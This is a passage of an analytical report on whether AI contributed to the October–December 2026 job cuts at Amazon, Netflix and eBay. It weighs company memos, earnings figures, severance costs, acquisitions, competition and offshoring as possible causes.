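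More recent job advertisements describe Amazon's use of AI in software work. In one for its Builder Operations team, which manages release pipelines and how engineers detect and fix faults in live systems, Amazon wrote that AI agents "already operate in production". In another, it sought people to explore uses for StoreGen, an AI technology for its software teams, and wrote that "we don't yet know exactly what needs to be built". So AI was doing some operational work that engineers used to do, while Amazon was still hiring engineers to find out how much more it could do.

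Figures for how much AI employees use are a poor guide to whether it has replaced workers, because unnecessary tasks can inflate them. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported in May that Amazon had begun to deploy MeshClaw widely. This in-house tool lets employees create agents that connect to workplace software and carry out tasks. Some employees said that colleagues were using it for unnecessary tasks to raise the number of tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) recorded against their names. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Amazon shut down an unofficial leaderboard, KiroRank, the same month.

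Reuters' *AI Turns Engineers and Project Managers into 'Builders'* described a test at Ring and Blink, Amazon's home-security brands, in which hundreds of product staff traded their traditional titles for "builder", with "builder leads" above them. Changing titles does not itself remove jobs, but when AI lets a product manager write a working prototype, or an engineer draft the product plan, a team may eventually need fewer of each. Ring and Blink make devices, so the test took place close to the teams that Amazon cut on October 28.

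None of these sources links a specific AI tool to a job cut in October, and neither does Reuters, whose reporting underlies most accounts of both rounds. A link is plausible but undocumented, and the size of the rounds does little to show whether AI caused them. If AI raised each person's output by 10% in a hypothetical software group of 2,750 people, 2,500 people could do the same work, and Amazon could cut 250 jobs without delaying anything. A modest improvement could therefore explain the whole October 28 round, but so could cancelling a couple of medium-sized projects.

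The 10% example also depends on Amazon wanting the same amount of software as before. If it wanted 10% more, it would keep all 2,750 people. Amazon's leaders have usually described AI as a way to build more, and faster. Holding output steady and spending less on salaries is therefore a choice by managers that the technology alone doesn't force on them.

### The October 27 memo on software engineers

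The day before the devices cuts, Amazon published a memo about AI to its software engineers and their managers. Terk Terkowitz, an engineer and vice president in the Stores division, signed it. The memo introduced a new version of the role guideline, which sets out what Amazon expects of its software engineers.

Terkowitz (2026) wrote in the memo *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that whatever the best practices of the future turn out to be, "AI will be at the center of software engineering practice." He told engineers who had not yet adopted AI to start as soon as possible, because those who didn't learn risked "being left behind". He considered the change faster and more fundamental than the move to cloud computing.

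The guideline itself is more conservative. Amazon's senior engineers debated whether to write AI into it, but decided not to define good AI practice because they expected any definition to look outdated within a year. They based the guideline on what they thought would stay the same, namely an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) summed up the revision as putting results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses.

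Terkowitz spent much of the memo on measurement. He called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" as measures of an engineer's work, and warned that turning them into targets would raise costs and add complexity. He still defended their use, saying they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That correlation does not by itself show that AI raised output, because strong teams may adopt new tools early and also deliver more, in which case they would have been ahead without AI.

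Terkowitz's advice could both reassure and worry an engineer who fears losing a job. He wrote that if AI doesn't help with someone's work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and asked engineers in that position to document the reasons and take them to their manager. But he also encouraged managers to compare a team's heaviest AI users (the 90th percentile) with its lightest (the 10th). The consultant Mark Neely wrote in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (2026), "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." A manager who had to choose 20 people to dismiss could use such a comparison, though nobody has reported that any manager did.

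The memo gives no reason for layoffs. Terkowitz described engineers who combine AI with their own judgment to build new things, and did not argue that Amazon needed fewer of them. The memo is at most indirect evidence about the October 28 cuts. It confirms that Amazon's senior engineers thought AI was already raising output on the teams that used it most, which is one of the conditions for replacing workers with AI. It does not show whether any of those teams were in the devices unit, or whether managers there used the gain to cut staff.

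The one-day gap between the memo and the layoffs is not further evidence of a link between them. Amazon publishes about AI constantly. If it put out one notable item a week, on a random day, the chance that a given layoff would fall on the same day or the day after would be two in seven, or 29%. With several rounds of layoffs a year, such a coincidence is likely to happen eventually. The October 28 round also fell on the day Amazon announced an alarm clock and the day before its quarterly results. Most of the people dismissed were programmers, which makes a memo about programmers seem relevant, but Terkowitz was writing from a different division to software engineers across Amazon. The guideline had been debated at length, and Robinson described a thorough review in her message, so work on both documents probably began well before that week.

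Better evidence would be a message from the devices unit that mentioned both staffing and AI, such as an instruction to staff the next product on the assumption that AI would write part of the code. Layoffs concentrated among the employees who used AI least would also be evidence, because they would suggest that AI affected who was cut, even if it did not determine how many.

### The December 1 round and the reported denial

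Amazon cut office jobs again on Tuesday, December 1, while its cloud business was holding its annual conference in Las Vegas. Reuters' unnamed source once more put the number at fewer than 1,000. The cuts covered teams working on books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to other businesses. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that a few hundred employees were affected, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon did not publish a total or a breakdown by unit.

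Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesperson, said the company had "adjusted parts of our teams in particular businesses" because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". The second quotation repeats word for word the reason Amazon gave on October 7. Glasser also said Amazon wanted to be "best set up to move fast as we innovate for customers", which is close to what the company told Reuters about its robotics cuts in March. Amazon has now used much the same sentences about cuts in warehouse robotics, retail engineering, books and human resources. A single cause is unlikely to explain them all, so the wording is poor evidence of what caused any of them.

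Human resources is the only unit whose place on the December list has an obvious explanation. A company that has removed 30,000 office jobs needs fewer people to recruit, train and administer its staff. AI tools can answer routine questions about pay and leave, which may have reduced the work further, but the fall in headcount alone would have reduced it somewhat.

Outlets disagreed about AI's role in the cuts, though they worked from nearly the same facts. Nair (2026), in *We've made a difficult decision*, presented the round as Amazon restructuring teams while it "shifts its focus towards artificial intelligence". The outlet made that link itself, as nothing in Glasser's statement supports it. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) introduced the same cuts only as restructuring that was continuing into late 2026.

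By contrast, Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, reported that Amazon was "making a point of saying" that AI had nothing to do with the cuts. An explicit denial would be stronger evidence than silence, but this one is thinly sourced. Grace L. reported it in her own words without attributing it to a named speaker, and the Glasser statement she quoted doesn't mention AI. A day later, EconoTimes reported only that Amazon "has not said" AI directly caused the cuts. A headline writer could easily turn that silence into a denial.

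According to Grace L., Amazon said it made the December cuts because it wanted a leaner structure and less of the bureaucracy that had built up during the pandemic hiring boom. This closely matches what Jassy said at Davos in January about an earlier round of cuts, so the December denial may be his January one applied to a new round. Until a quotation from December turns up, the report is weak evidence about the December cuts and no evidence about the two October rounds.

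Grace L. gave a clearer source for a second claim, that the December layoffs were part of cuts Amazon had already announced. She wrote that Amazon had said this to MyNorthwest, a Seattle news outlet. The layoffs may have been part of the earlier 30,000 cuts, some of which might have taken most of a year to carry out. In that case, the reasons Galetti gave for those cuts would also apply to December, and adding the December jobs to the 30,000 would count them twice. The layoffs could instead have been part of the Stores reorganisation that Amazon confirmed on October 7, since many of them fell in the same division. The October round would then be bigger than it first appeared, and Amazon has still not explained what the reorganisation was for.

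## Netflix's cuts of October 14

On October 14, a week after Amazon's first October round, Netflix told employees that it would cut nearly 1,000 positions, about 6% of its workforce. It was the company's largest round of cuts since 2022. There is much better evidence that slowing growth led to the cuts than that AI did. But slowing growth doesn't explain why the cuts fell mainly on the product, technology, legal and human resources teams, and AI may have had some influence there.

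The week before the cuts, the Hollywood news outlet Puck reported that Netflix was planning a "restructuring" because of stagnating streaming numbers and a lower share price, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix axes 1,000 jobs* (2026).

In its memo to staff, Netflix named the four groups that would lose the most jobs, which implies lighter cuts among the people who choose programmes, market them and sell advertising. But Netflix also replaced its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, with Peter Rice, who used to run Walt Disney's television business. Stout (2026) reported in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* that the head of film, Dan Lin, was also leaving, along with Lin's deputy and the director of original series.

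The product division was already changing before October. TheWrap's *Netflix Product Team Hit With Layoffs* described an earlier round that removed dozens of its 6,000 employees, shortly after Elizabeth Stone, the chief technology officer, took charge of product as well. Putting two departments under one executive may leave some managers and support staff doing the same job, which could explain some of the October cuts even if AI played no part in them.

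### The memo to staff

Netflix's co-chief executives, Greg Peters and Ted Sarandos, centered the memo on priorities. They wrote that the business was "strong and growing" and that Netflix would "invest aggressively in high-impact areas", which they said meant "making focused choices across the business".

The argument has a gap, because Netflix was earning more than $3 billion a quarter and could have paid for new investment while keeping the 1,000 employees, though at a lower profit margin. Investors watch margins closely, but the passages quoted in the press don't mention them or define "high-impact areas". If those areas included AI, Netflix was cutting jobs partly to fund AI, but the phrase could just as well mean live sport, games or advertising.

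Peters and Sarandos described how they allocate people and money as "disciplined", but that word is also too general to show whether the cuts were tied to AI. They had used it in February to explain why Netflix would not raise its offer for Warner Bros., saying "we've always been disciplined" (Netflix, 2026).

The quoted passages don't mention competition either. Jayaprakash and Mehraj, who saw the memo, mentioned YouTube and older media companies in their opening sentence, but as their own description of Netflix's situation. Peters and Sarandos may well have agreed, but in those passages they did not tell staff that competition was the reason for the cuts.

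None of the memo passages quoted by ABC News, CBS News, Jayaprakash and Mehraj or The A.V. Club mentions AI. These are only excerpts, but the memo probably did not give AI as a main reason for the cuts, because reporters at several organisations had it and a sentence blaming AI for 1,000 job losses would have made an obvious headline. Even so, its omission is weak evidence about the actual cause. Netflix declined to comment further.

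### Third-quarter results and the cost of the cuts

Netflix published its third-quarter results on October 20, six days after the memo. The table combines figures from Ortutay and Chapman's *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026), EconoTimes' *Netflix Forecasts 26% Fourth-Quarter Margin With Job-Cut Impact* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Q3 2026* (2026). Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax.

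| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.51 billion | $12.87 billion | $13.44 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 17% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Operating margin | 28.2% | 34.6% | 26% |
| Net income | $2.55 billion | $3.66 billion | $2.79 billion |

The reported 37% rise in operating income overstates Netflix's improvement, because a tax dispute in Brazil had reduced profit a year earlier. Netflix's *FINAL Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) said the dispute had pulled its operating margin below the forecast 31.5%. At 31.5%, operating income in the third quarter of 2025 would have been about $3.6 billion, and the increase to $4.46 billion in 2026 would have been 23%. Even growth of 23% shows that Netflix did not cut jobs because it had run out of money.

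The weak point was revenue growth of 11.8%, which Stout called the slowest in three years. Netflix also lowered its forecast for 2026 advertising revenue from about $3 billion to $2.7 billion because some advertising products had taken longer to introduce than expected. Its shares fell by about 4% to 7% in after-hours trading, depending on when each reporter checked.

Peters and Sarandos told staff in the memo that Netflix was on track to meet its full-year forecast, and the results show that this was accurate for the main targets. In July, Netflix's *FINAL Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) had forecast revenue of $51.0 billion to $51.4 billion and an operating margin of 31.5%. In October, Netflix still expected a 31.5% margin, with revenue of $51.1 billion, near the bottom of the July range. However, the advertising target had slipped.

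EconoTimes reported that Netflix expected the job cuts to take about 1.2 percentage points off its fourth-quarter margin. On revenue of $13.44 billion, that is about $161 million, or roughly $160,000 for each of 1,000 employees. Severance is normally the largest immediate cost of a layoff, so this average suggests the terms were generous, though the memo passages in the press don't give them. The average may include other costs, and any salaries saved before the end of December would lower it. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the third-quarter margin had already absorbed the cost of the cuts, but that quarter ended two weeks before Netflix announced them.

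Netflix had forecast a margin of 33.2% for the third quarter and achieved 34.6%, which was worth about $180 million in extra operating income. So it could pay for the layoffs without missing its annual margin target.

The lasting effect on profit would be modest. If each departing employee cost $300,000 a year, which is an invented figure, Netflix would save $300 million annually. That is 0.6% of its 2026 revenue and 1.5% of the roughly $20 billion it spends on programmes each year. The savings could lift the margin slightly, or pay for a few more series or some AI computing, but they would be too small to make a major difference to any of these.

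Stout reported that on the earnings call, Peters and Sarandos linked the change of content chief to a soft American market. "I know that we could do better," Sarandos said. Stout's article does not mention any remark on the call about AI and headcount, but it was written for people who make television, who would care more about the programmes.

### The cuts of 2022

Netflix had last made large cuts in the spring of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It dismissed about 150 people in May and about 300 in June. Next TV's *Netflix Cuts Another 316 Workers* put the total since April at around 600, while Jayaprakash and Mehraj counted about 450 in the two main rounds. These totals were 4% to 5% of Netflix's workforce, which the Los Angeles Times' *Layoffs at Netflix have some staffers questioning company strategy and culture* (2022) put at roughly 11,300.

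Netflix made its 2022 cuts because it had lost 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter and expected to lose another 2 million in the second. Wanna (2022) reported that by mid-May the company's share price was more than 70% below its peak of six months earlier. In June, Sarandos and Reed Hastings, then his co-chief executive, told staff that they regretted "not seeing our slowing revenue growth earlier".

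The 2022 cuts are evidence that Netflix will dismiss people when growth slows, even without generative AI to do their work. But in 2026 it made a bigger cut in response to a smaller problem: revenue was still growing by nearly 12%, and the share price had fallen by 42% in a year. If slowing growth were the only cause, the 2026 round would probably have been smaller than the 2022 round. Other factors, such as AI, four years of hiring, or pressure from investors after the failed Warner bid, may have made Netflix more willing to cut.

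### What Netflix was doing with AI

In its July 2026 letter to shareholders, Netflix described its use of AI in three areas, which Earnings Whispers' *Netflix Second Quarter 2026 Earnings* (2026) summarised as the member experience, advertising, and series and films. The absence of legal work and human resources from that list is weak evidence that Netflix doesn't use AI in them, because a company has little reason to tell shareholders how its lawyers review contracts.

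The clearest example of AI saving labour comes from production. Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that generative AI had helped create a collapsing building for *The Eternaut*, an Argentine series, ten times faster than ordinary visual-effects tools would have. This saved time for visual-effects artists, who are unlikely to belong to the product, legal or human resources teams. If AI were replacing people in film production at Netflix, the job losses should be mainly among these artists and at the studios that employ them.

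Netflix announced in May 2025 that it would use generative AI to blend advertisers' images with the look of its shows. This may reduce the work of designers at advertising agencies, but it gives Netflix's own engineers another product to build and maintain.

Recommendation is closer to the work of the teams that lost jobs. Netflix has used machine learning to choose what to show each member for about two decades. It reported 325 million paid memberships at the end of 2025, and employees never arranged those home screens by hand, so the technology did not take that job from anyone. Newer systems might reduce the work of maintaining the technology, though. Netflix engineers wrote in March 2025 that their many specialised recommendation models had become costly to maintain, and that they were building one large model whose knowledge the others could share. If ten engineers each look after one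 model and a shared model takes over half of the common work, Netflix might need only seven or eight of them for maintenance, and it might move the others to games or live events.

In their accounts of the October cuts, ABC News, CBS News, and Jayaprakash and Mehraj do not name any AI tool that had taken over work from the people who were leaving, or say how much work such a tool did. Netflix's technology, legal and human resources staff presumably had access to some AI tools, since by October 2026 any large company could buy ones that write code, compare contracts or answer employees' questions about leave.

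### The case for AI as a cause

The best evidence that AI contributed to the cuts is the list of affected teams. Programmers, product managers, lawyers and human resources staff spend much of their time on code, documents and routine questions, which AI tools handle fairly well. These tools are less useful for persuading an actor to sign or judging whether a script will find an audience, and Netflix appears to have cut fewer jobs in content programming. The size of the round compared with 2022 is also consistent with a cause that did not exist then.

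The list fits ordinary cost-cutting nearly as well. Legal and human resources departments bring in no revenue, and managers often look there first for savings. A company that expects to hire fewer people also needs fewer recruiters. The Warner deal might have kept Netflix's lawyers and human resources staff busy before the company withdrew in February, but nobody has reported that Netflix hired extra people for it.

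The delay to Netflix's advertising products is evidence against replacement by AI, at least in that part of the business. If AI had made engineers so productive that Netflix had too many, the company could have moved some of them to the late products. Instead it cut technology jobs and, six days later, lowered its advertising forecast by $300 million because the products were behind schedule. The evidence is not conclusive, since adding programmers can slow a late project down, and the delay may have been in negotiations with advertising partners.

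Netflix may instead have been reorganising around AI, employing fewer traditional product developers and more people to build AI features. The promise to invest in "high-impact areas" is compatible with this explanation, but later job advertisements would be better evidence.

### The case for competition and headcount growth

Two weeks before the cuts, Sarandos said at a Bloomberg conference that Netflix was "not growing as fast as I want us to", The A.V. Club reported. He quickly added that the business was "great and growing fine". The first remark is good evidence of motive because he made it before he had to defend any layoffs and it was unflattering to the company.

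Netflix competes for viewers with Disney+ and Amazon's Prime Video, and also with YouTube and TikTok, where users film most of the videos at their own expense. Netflix has to buy or make nearly everything it shows, so it can't match YouTube's and TikTok's costs by making its own programmes a little more cheaply. Paramount had also become a larger competitor just before the layoffs, when it completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and brought HBO Max and Paramount+ together in a company called Skydance.

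Analysts disagree with Netflix about how badly this competition has hurt it. Netflix told shareholders in July that engagement, the time members spend watching, was "healthy". Stout noted that total viewing rose 2% in the first half of 2026, but cited an estimate from the investment bank Jefferies that the average member's monthly viewing had fallen from 66 hours in early 2023 to about 49. Some of that drop may come from Netflix's crackdown on shared passwords. When two households that shared an account each buy their own, average viewing per member halves even if nobody watches less.

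Falling viewing per member matters most for advertising, since Netflix can show fewer advertisements to someone who watches less. Ross Benes, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that Netflix might be approaching a ceiling on subscriptions and had not found another major source of revenue. Advertising was supposed to be that source, but second-quarter advertising revenue was $618 million, 7.2% below what analysts expected, according to S&P Global (2026). By the day of the layoffs, Netflix's leaders had good reason to expect slower growth than they had planned.

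Netflix's workforce had also grown by about 42% since 2022, from 11,300 to 16,000. Annual revenue grew by about 43% between 2022 and 2025, from $31.6 billion to $45.2 billion, so revenue per employee stayed at roughly $2.8 million. On these figures, the hiring was not obviously excessive for the business Netflix already had.

Netflix may still have hired too many people for the growth that followed. Suppose it had staffed itself for another year of 16% growth, as in 2025, but grew only 11.5%. If its staffing needs rise in line with revenue, it would have about 4% too many people, or some 600 of its 16,000 employees. That would account for more than half of the cuts without any role for AI. The assumption is crude, since Netflix doesn't need twice as many lawyers to serve twice as many subscribers, but the estimate shows that a fairly small shortfall in growth can make hundreds of jobs look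 unnecessary.

Competition is a weaker explanation for which teams Netflix cut. If American viewers were losing interest in Netflix's shows, dismissing lawyers and product managers would not improve them. It would free a little money for programmes, and Netflix did say it would license more of them. Mullick (2026), in *Netflix layoffs reveal Hollywood-tech culture clash*, instead interpreted the layoffs as exposing a conflict between the company's Hollywood executives and its Silicon Valley technologists. A victory for the Hollywood executives would explain the cuts to technology teams, but would hardly explain why the content and film chiefs were removed in the same week.

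Netflix also needs less reason to dismiss people than most companies do. It cut a third of its 120 or so employees in 2001, when it was short of money, and found that those who remained got more done. *25 years ago, Netflix laid off a third of its employees* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the company's "keeper test", which managers use to decide who stays, to that experience. Patty McCord, then head of human resources, began asking which skills the company would need next, even if that meant replacing good employees. Peters and Sarandos have not described the October cuts in those terms. But a manager who asked McCord's question in 2026 might well have kept the engineers who worked best with AI. AI would then have affected who left Netflix, even if it did none of their work.

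## eBay's cuts of October 21

eBay gave investors a clearer reason for its October cuts than Amazon or Netflix gave for theirs. A week after the announcement, its chief financial officer said the cuts would free resources for the areas where eBay expects the most growth. AI products are among those areas, so eBay may have cut some jobs partly to fund AI. The evidence that AI had taken over anyone's work is much thinner.

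### The memo

Jamie Iannone, eBay's chief executive since 2020, sent the memo on the evening of Tuesday, October 20. Reuters obtained a copy, and eBay confirmed the cuts on Wednesday. According to Morton, who runs a news site for online sellers, Iannone told staff that the strategy was working and that eBay had to make "thoughtful choices about where we focus and invest". He then announced that eBay would cut its workforce by about 9%. The cuts were meant to simplify operations, sharpen priorities and move resources to areas with more room to grow.

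A spokesperson told Morton that eBay wanted to "continue to operate from a position of strength". The company didn't name the teams or countries that would lose jobs, so outsiders can't yet check whether the cuts fell on work that AI does well. Iannone promised to notify the affected employees within days. Anonymous posts on the message board TheLayoff.com alleged that meetings with managers were already appearing in calendars for Wednesday.

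The passages of the memo quoted in the press don't mention AI. As with Netflix's memo, the rest may mention it, but probably not as a main reason for the cuts, because Reuters would have reported that.

### 1,000 jobs or 1,100

Reports disagree about how many jobs eBay cut. *eBay 全球裁员 9%，约 1100 人受影响* (杨, 2026) gives a figure of about 1,100 in its headline, but reports in the text that eBay told the news agency AFP it was cutting about 1,000. *eBay to cut about 1,000 jobs in second round of layoffs* (Betz, 2026) also gives the lower figure.

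The higher figure is almost certainly 9% of the 12,300 people eBay employed at the end of 2025, which comes to 1,107. That headcount was out of date by October because eBay had cut 800 jobs in February. The February cuts left about 11,500 employees, and 9% of that is 1,035. In May, Ryan Cohen, the GameStop chief executive who wants to buy eBay, complained about its "11-and-a-half-thousand employees".

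Even 11,500 is only an estimate, because eBay has since hired some people, lost others and taken on the staff of Depop, the second-hand clothing marketplace it bought in July. If these changes added a hypothetical 500 employees, the base would be 12,000 and a 9% cut would be 1,080 jobs. The rounding of the percentage matters more, because "approximately 9%" could mean 8.5% to 9.5%, or 978 to 1,093 jobs on a base of 11,500. "About 1,000" is the better figure to use because it came from eBay and fits the more recent headcount.

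### The earlier rounds

eBay had announced three other rounds since the start of 2023. The table draws on Fortune (2024), Michigan Public's *EBay to lay off 1,000 workers as tech job losses continue* (2024), Bloomberg's *EBay Is Laying Off About 800 Workers, 6% of Global Workforce* (2026) and the growth figures in 杨's article.

| Round | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason eBay gave | Sales at the time |
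|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | About 500 | 4% | Consumers were spending less after the pandemic boom in online shopping | Slowing |
| January 2024 | About 1,000 | 9% | Staff and expenses had outgrown the business | Up 3% in 2023 |
| February 2026 | About 800 | 6% | To reinvest and match the company's structure to its priorities | Up 8% in 2025 |
| October 2026 | About 1,000 | 9% | To simplify operations and move resources to growing areas | Up 17% in the first half of 2026 |

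eBay's public explanation for its job cuts changed over the first three rounds. In 2023 and 2024 the company presented the cuts as a response to trouble. Iannone wrote in January 2024 that headcount and expenses "have outpaced the growth of our business", which is close to an admission of over-hiring. By February 2026 the company was talking about reinvestment, and it said it would keep hiring in key areas. HCAMag's *eBay cuts 800 jobs, extending tech’s long restructuring cycle* obscures this change by describing all three rounds as having much the same purpose, to streamline operations and reset costs.

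The 2024 explanation would not fit the October 2026 cuts. eBay's revenue in 2025 was $11.1 billion, or about $900,000 for each of its 12,300 employees. In the first three quarters of 2026, its revenue was about $9.4 billion, an annual rate of $12.5 billion. With 11,500 employees, that is $1.09 million each, an increase of roughly a fifth. Counting Depop's staff would lower the 2026 figure somewhat, but revenue was clearly growing faster than headcount.

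That increase in revenue per employee is weak evidence of AI's effect, because it is a poor measure of how much work each person does. eBay earns most of its money from a percentage of each sale. When a collector pays $2,000 for a trading card instead of $200, eBay collects far more in fees for about the same work by its staff. Collectibles were one of the main sources of eBay's growth in 2026.

eBay's January 2024 cuts were about as large as the October ones, and generative AI tools were far weaker then. The size of the October cuts is therefore weak evidence that AI caused them.

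### Third-quarter results

eBay published its third-quarter results on October 28. Morton (2026), in *eBay Q3 2026 Earnings*, reported that revenue was up 14% to $3.2 billion and that the value of goods sold on eBay's marketplaces was up 15%. But part of the growth came from acquisitions. Without them, and adjusted for exchange rates, revenue growth slowed from 14% in the second quarter to 11% in the third.

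Net income fell 16% from a year earlier to $501 million, and the operating margin fell from 20.3% to 19.2%. The quarter had ended three weeks before Iannone's memo, so eBay's managers must have known roughly what these numbers were when they announced the cuts. Outsiders knew only about the strong first half.

On the earnings call, Peggy Alford, the chief financial officer, linked the layoffs directly to freeing resources for eBay's highest growth priorities. Her explanation deserves more weight than the spokesperson's statement about strength because she was speaking to investors, and it is consistent with the memo. However, Morton paraphrased her remark, and "growth priorities" covers many kinds of spending.

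Sales and marketing expenses had the largest visible increase, rising 23% to $747 million, about $140 million more than in the same quarter of 2025. Morton attributed the rise to Depop and other strategic priorities.

The job cuts could pay for only part of the extra marketing. If each departing employee cost eBay $200,000 a year, which is an invented figure, cutting 1,035 jobs would save $207 million a year, or $52 million a quarter. That would cover a little over a third of the extra spending. If eBay kept the money as profit instead, its operating margin would rise by 1.6 percentage points, which would more than reverse the year's decline.

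In a filing with the US securities regulator on October 22, eBay estimated that the cuts would cost $130 million to $150 million, mostly in severance and benefits. That is $126,000 to $145,000 for each of 1,035 jobs, somewhat less than the Netflix average. At the invented salary, eBay would need about eight months of savings to cover that cost.

eBay could have paid for its growth plans without cutting jobs. It spent $689 million on buying back its own shares in the third quarter and another $138 million on dividends, $78 million more in total than the free cash it generated. A smaller buyback would have released the same money as the layoffs. Alford's explanation is still credible, but it describes a choice about who should bear the cost of growth, and eBay chose its employees over its shareholders.

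### Depop

Buying Depop could have led to job cuts if the two companies had people doing the same work, or if eBay needed money to make Depop grow.

Overlap with Depop's staff can't explain eBay's February layoffs, because eBay didn't own Depop yet. It had only agreed to buy the company, and the deal closed on July 30, according to Morton's *eBay Q3 2026 Pre-Earnings Commentary & Highlights* (2026). Fox Business' *eBay cuts 800 jobs across company operations* mentioned the purchase alongside the layoffs, and Retail Dive wrote incorrectly that eBay had already acquired Depop.

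The timing fits the October cuts better. Iannone sent his memo nearly 12 weeks after the deal closed, long enough for managers to compare the two companies' finance and human resources departments. But Depop's size limits how many jobs can overlap. If Depop had 500 employees, again an invented figure, and all of them did the same work as someone at eBay, overlap would explain at most 500 of the 1,035 cuts. The real number would be much lower, because eBay bought Depop to keep it running and needs people to do that.

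The need for money is a stronger explanation. Without its recent acquisitions, eBay had 136 million active buyers in the third quarter, the same as in the second quarter and only 1% more than a year before. The acquisitions of Depop and Tise, a Norwegian second-hand marketplace, brought the total to 147 million. About 90% of Depop's users are under 34. eBay therefore has good reason to spend heavily on Depop, but analysts at Wells Fargo and Citizens had downgraded eBay's shares over that spending and over competition from Vinted, another second-hand clothing marketplace. Cutting jobs elsewhere lets eBay keep up the spending while limiting the damage to profit.

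eBay was also changing who ran several of these businesses. The vice president in charge of buyers, sellers and consumer-to-consumer trade left in the third quarter, as did the head of TCGPlayer, its trading-card marketplace. Renee Paradise returned to lead the fashion business, and eBay created a new post to run Europe. New managers often reorganise their teams, so some of the October cuts might have followed from these appointments.

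### GameStop

Cohen's campaign gave eBay another reason to look lean. His $56 billion offer in May included a plan to save $2 billion a year on marketing, product development and administration. He told one interviewer that "a business like eBay can be run from my house". After the board rejected the offer, he kept making his case to shareholders and gave long interviews to people who make videos for eBay sellers (Morton, 2026, *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone Says He’s “Always Listening” As Seller Engagement Shrinks*).

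The October cuts don't look much like a smaller version of Cohen's plan. If each job cut saves $200,000, they would deliver about a tenth of the savings he wanted. eBay also raised its marketing budget by 23%, though marketing was one of the first things he proposed to cut.

But his campaign may have had a less direct effect. A board that turns down an offer has to persuade shareholders that they will do better without it, and falling profit makes that harder, particularly when the bidder owns nearly a tenth of the company. Announcing a 9% cut a week before reporting a 16% drop in profit shows investors that managers are already controlling costs. Iannone is familiar with this kind of pressure, because activist investors were demanding changes when he wrote the board a 10-page paper on how to revive eBay, before he became chief executive. None of this shows that Cohen caused the October cuts.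 At most, he may have led eBay to cut sooner or more deeply.

### Work moved abroad

Most of the evidence that eBay has been moving jobs abroad comes from the February round of cuts. That round fell mainly on employees in the United States, and Morton reported significant cuts to engineering, development, payments and finance positions at eBay's California offices. Some employees alleged that their jobs were going overseas, but eBay spoke only of reinvestment and priorities.

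No report about the October cuts is equally specific. The timetable is weak evidence that eBay was moving work to another office. eBay told staff in October but expected to complete most of the reduction only by March 2027, which would give departing employees five months to hand over their work. But eBay would also need time to consult employee representatives in European countries where the law requires it, whatever the reason for the cuts.

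Iannone wrote of reducing eBay's workforce by 9%, which suggests that many of the jobs will disappear, since refilling them all in cheaper countries would not shrink the workforce. However, his figure may not account for new hiring, and moving work abroad could still explain some of the cuts. Later job advertisements for eBay's offices in India and Ireland could help to settle the question.

### eBay's use of AI

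The AI tools that eBay talks about most do tasks for its customers. In *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone’s playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach* (Brady, 2026), an interview published on August 6, Iannone described "magical" listings, in which a seller holds a phone up to an item and AI helps describe it, price it and arrange shipping. He said that US sellers who use the feature post 50% more listings each and are more valuable customers.

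The comparison may overstate the tool's effect, because people with a lot to sell have more reason to try it. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it saves sellers' labour. Someone selling 20 coats might save 80 minutes by spending one minute on each listing instead of five. eBay employees never wrote those descriptions, so the tool doesn't make any eBay employee unnecessary. It might even create work for eBay, since more listings can lead to more disputes, questions and luxury handbags to authenticate.

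eBay has been more cautious about AI that shops on a buyer's behalf. It banned autonomous shopping agents from its marketplace, though Tech Newsday's *eBay cutting 800 jobs amid strategic realignment* noted that it had also worked with OpenAI on a web browser that can act for its user. The ban probably has more to do with income than with staffing. eBay made $575 million from advertising on its own platform in the third quarter, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest matching item is a poor audience for advertisements.

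Iannone told investors at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 8 that AI was a "real structural tailwind" and that listing tools and natural-language search were contributing to eBay's growth, according to *eBay Touts “New” Growth At Goldman Sachs* (Morton, 2026). If AI had let eBay run with fewer people, the conference would have been a natural place to say so, since investors tend to like that message. In Morton's account, however, Iannone talked about what AI did for buyers and sellers, which is also the focus of Brady's interview.

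eBay's own staff, like Netflix's, presumably had AI tools too, and a chatbot could answer many of the routine questions that eBay's sellers ask. The engineering, payments and finance jobs that eBay cut in February are also fairly exposed to AI. But those jobs are also among the easiest to move abroad, and employees who lost them in February complained about relocation. In explaining the October cuts, eBay offered no figures for how much code or how many support requests its AI tools handled.

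The case that eBay cut jobs to fund AI is stronger. At the Goldman Sachs conference, Iannone and Alford presented AI as one of four main sources of growth, along with sales between consumers, live-streamed auctions and vehicles. Six weeks later, Iannone told staff that eBay would move resources to its growing areas, so some of the money saved will probably pay for AI products. eBay later expanded its AI tools for listing items in bulk at a presentation for sellers, which *eBay Winter 2026 Seller Check-In* (Morton, 2026) covered on November 1.

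People Matters, a human resources publication, had already linked the February cuts to AI investment, but it relied on unspecified media reports. eBay has not disclosed how it will divide the October savings. The spending visible in its accounts suggests that more of the money will go to marketing Depop than to AI. Live-streamed auctions also need money, because eBay has been using coupons, advertising and lower fees to attract sellers and viewers.

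## Whether Amazon's job cuts pay for its AI spending

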